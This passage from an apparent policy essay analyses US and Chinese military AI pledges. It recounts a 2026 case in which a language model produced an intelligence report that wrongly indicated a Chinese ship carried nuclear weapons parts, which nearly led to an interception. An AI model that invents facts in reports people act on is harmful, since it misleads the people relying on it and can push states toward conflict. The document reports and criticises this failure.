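American officials also had a recent accident to think about. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report indicating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces hurriedly prepared to intercept it. CNN broke the story in September, and Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* that the software nearly misled the United States into a war with China. That may overstate the danger, since boarding a ship need not lead to war, but two nuclear powers would want to avoid the risk.

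People were involved at every step Biddle describes. An analyst produced the report and others prepared to act on it, so the rule Bessent announced in November would have changed nothing. A useful rule would have required someone to check the report against a source independent of the model.

Accident prevention explains only part of what the two governments did. If they had cared mainly about accidents, they would have had good reason to follow the Lima statement with talks on warning systems and testing, and Hegseth would have been slower to treat tests as obstacles. Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors worry about false data, AI that invents facts, and officers who overlook whatever the software leaves out. Those authors wrote little about the risk that AI could cause a conflict to escalate. Both militaries seem to want AI that works, which is a narrower concern than preventing an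 accidental war.

The two governments may simply have wanted to avoid accidents as long as doing so slowed nothing down. This explanation fits the record better than a serious attempt at reassurance or safety. It would also explain why the pledges have done so little about the fear that Buckley found in the Chinese papers. That fear was mostly of a deliberate US attack, which an incident channel does not address.
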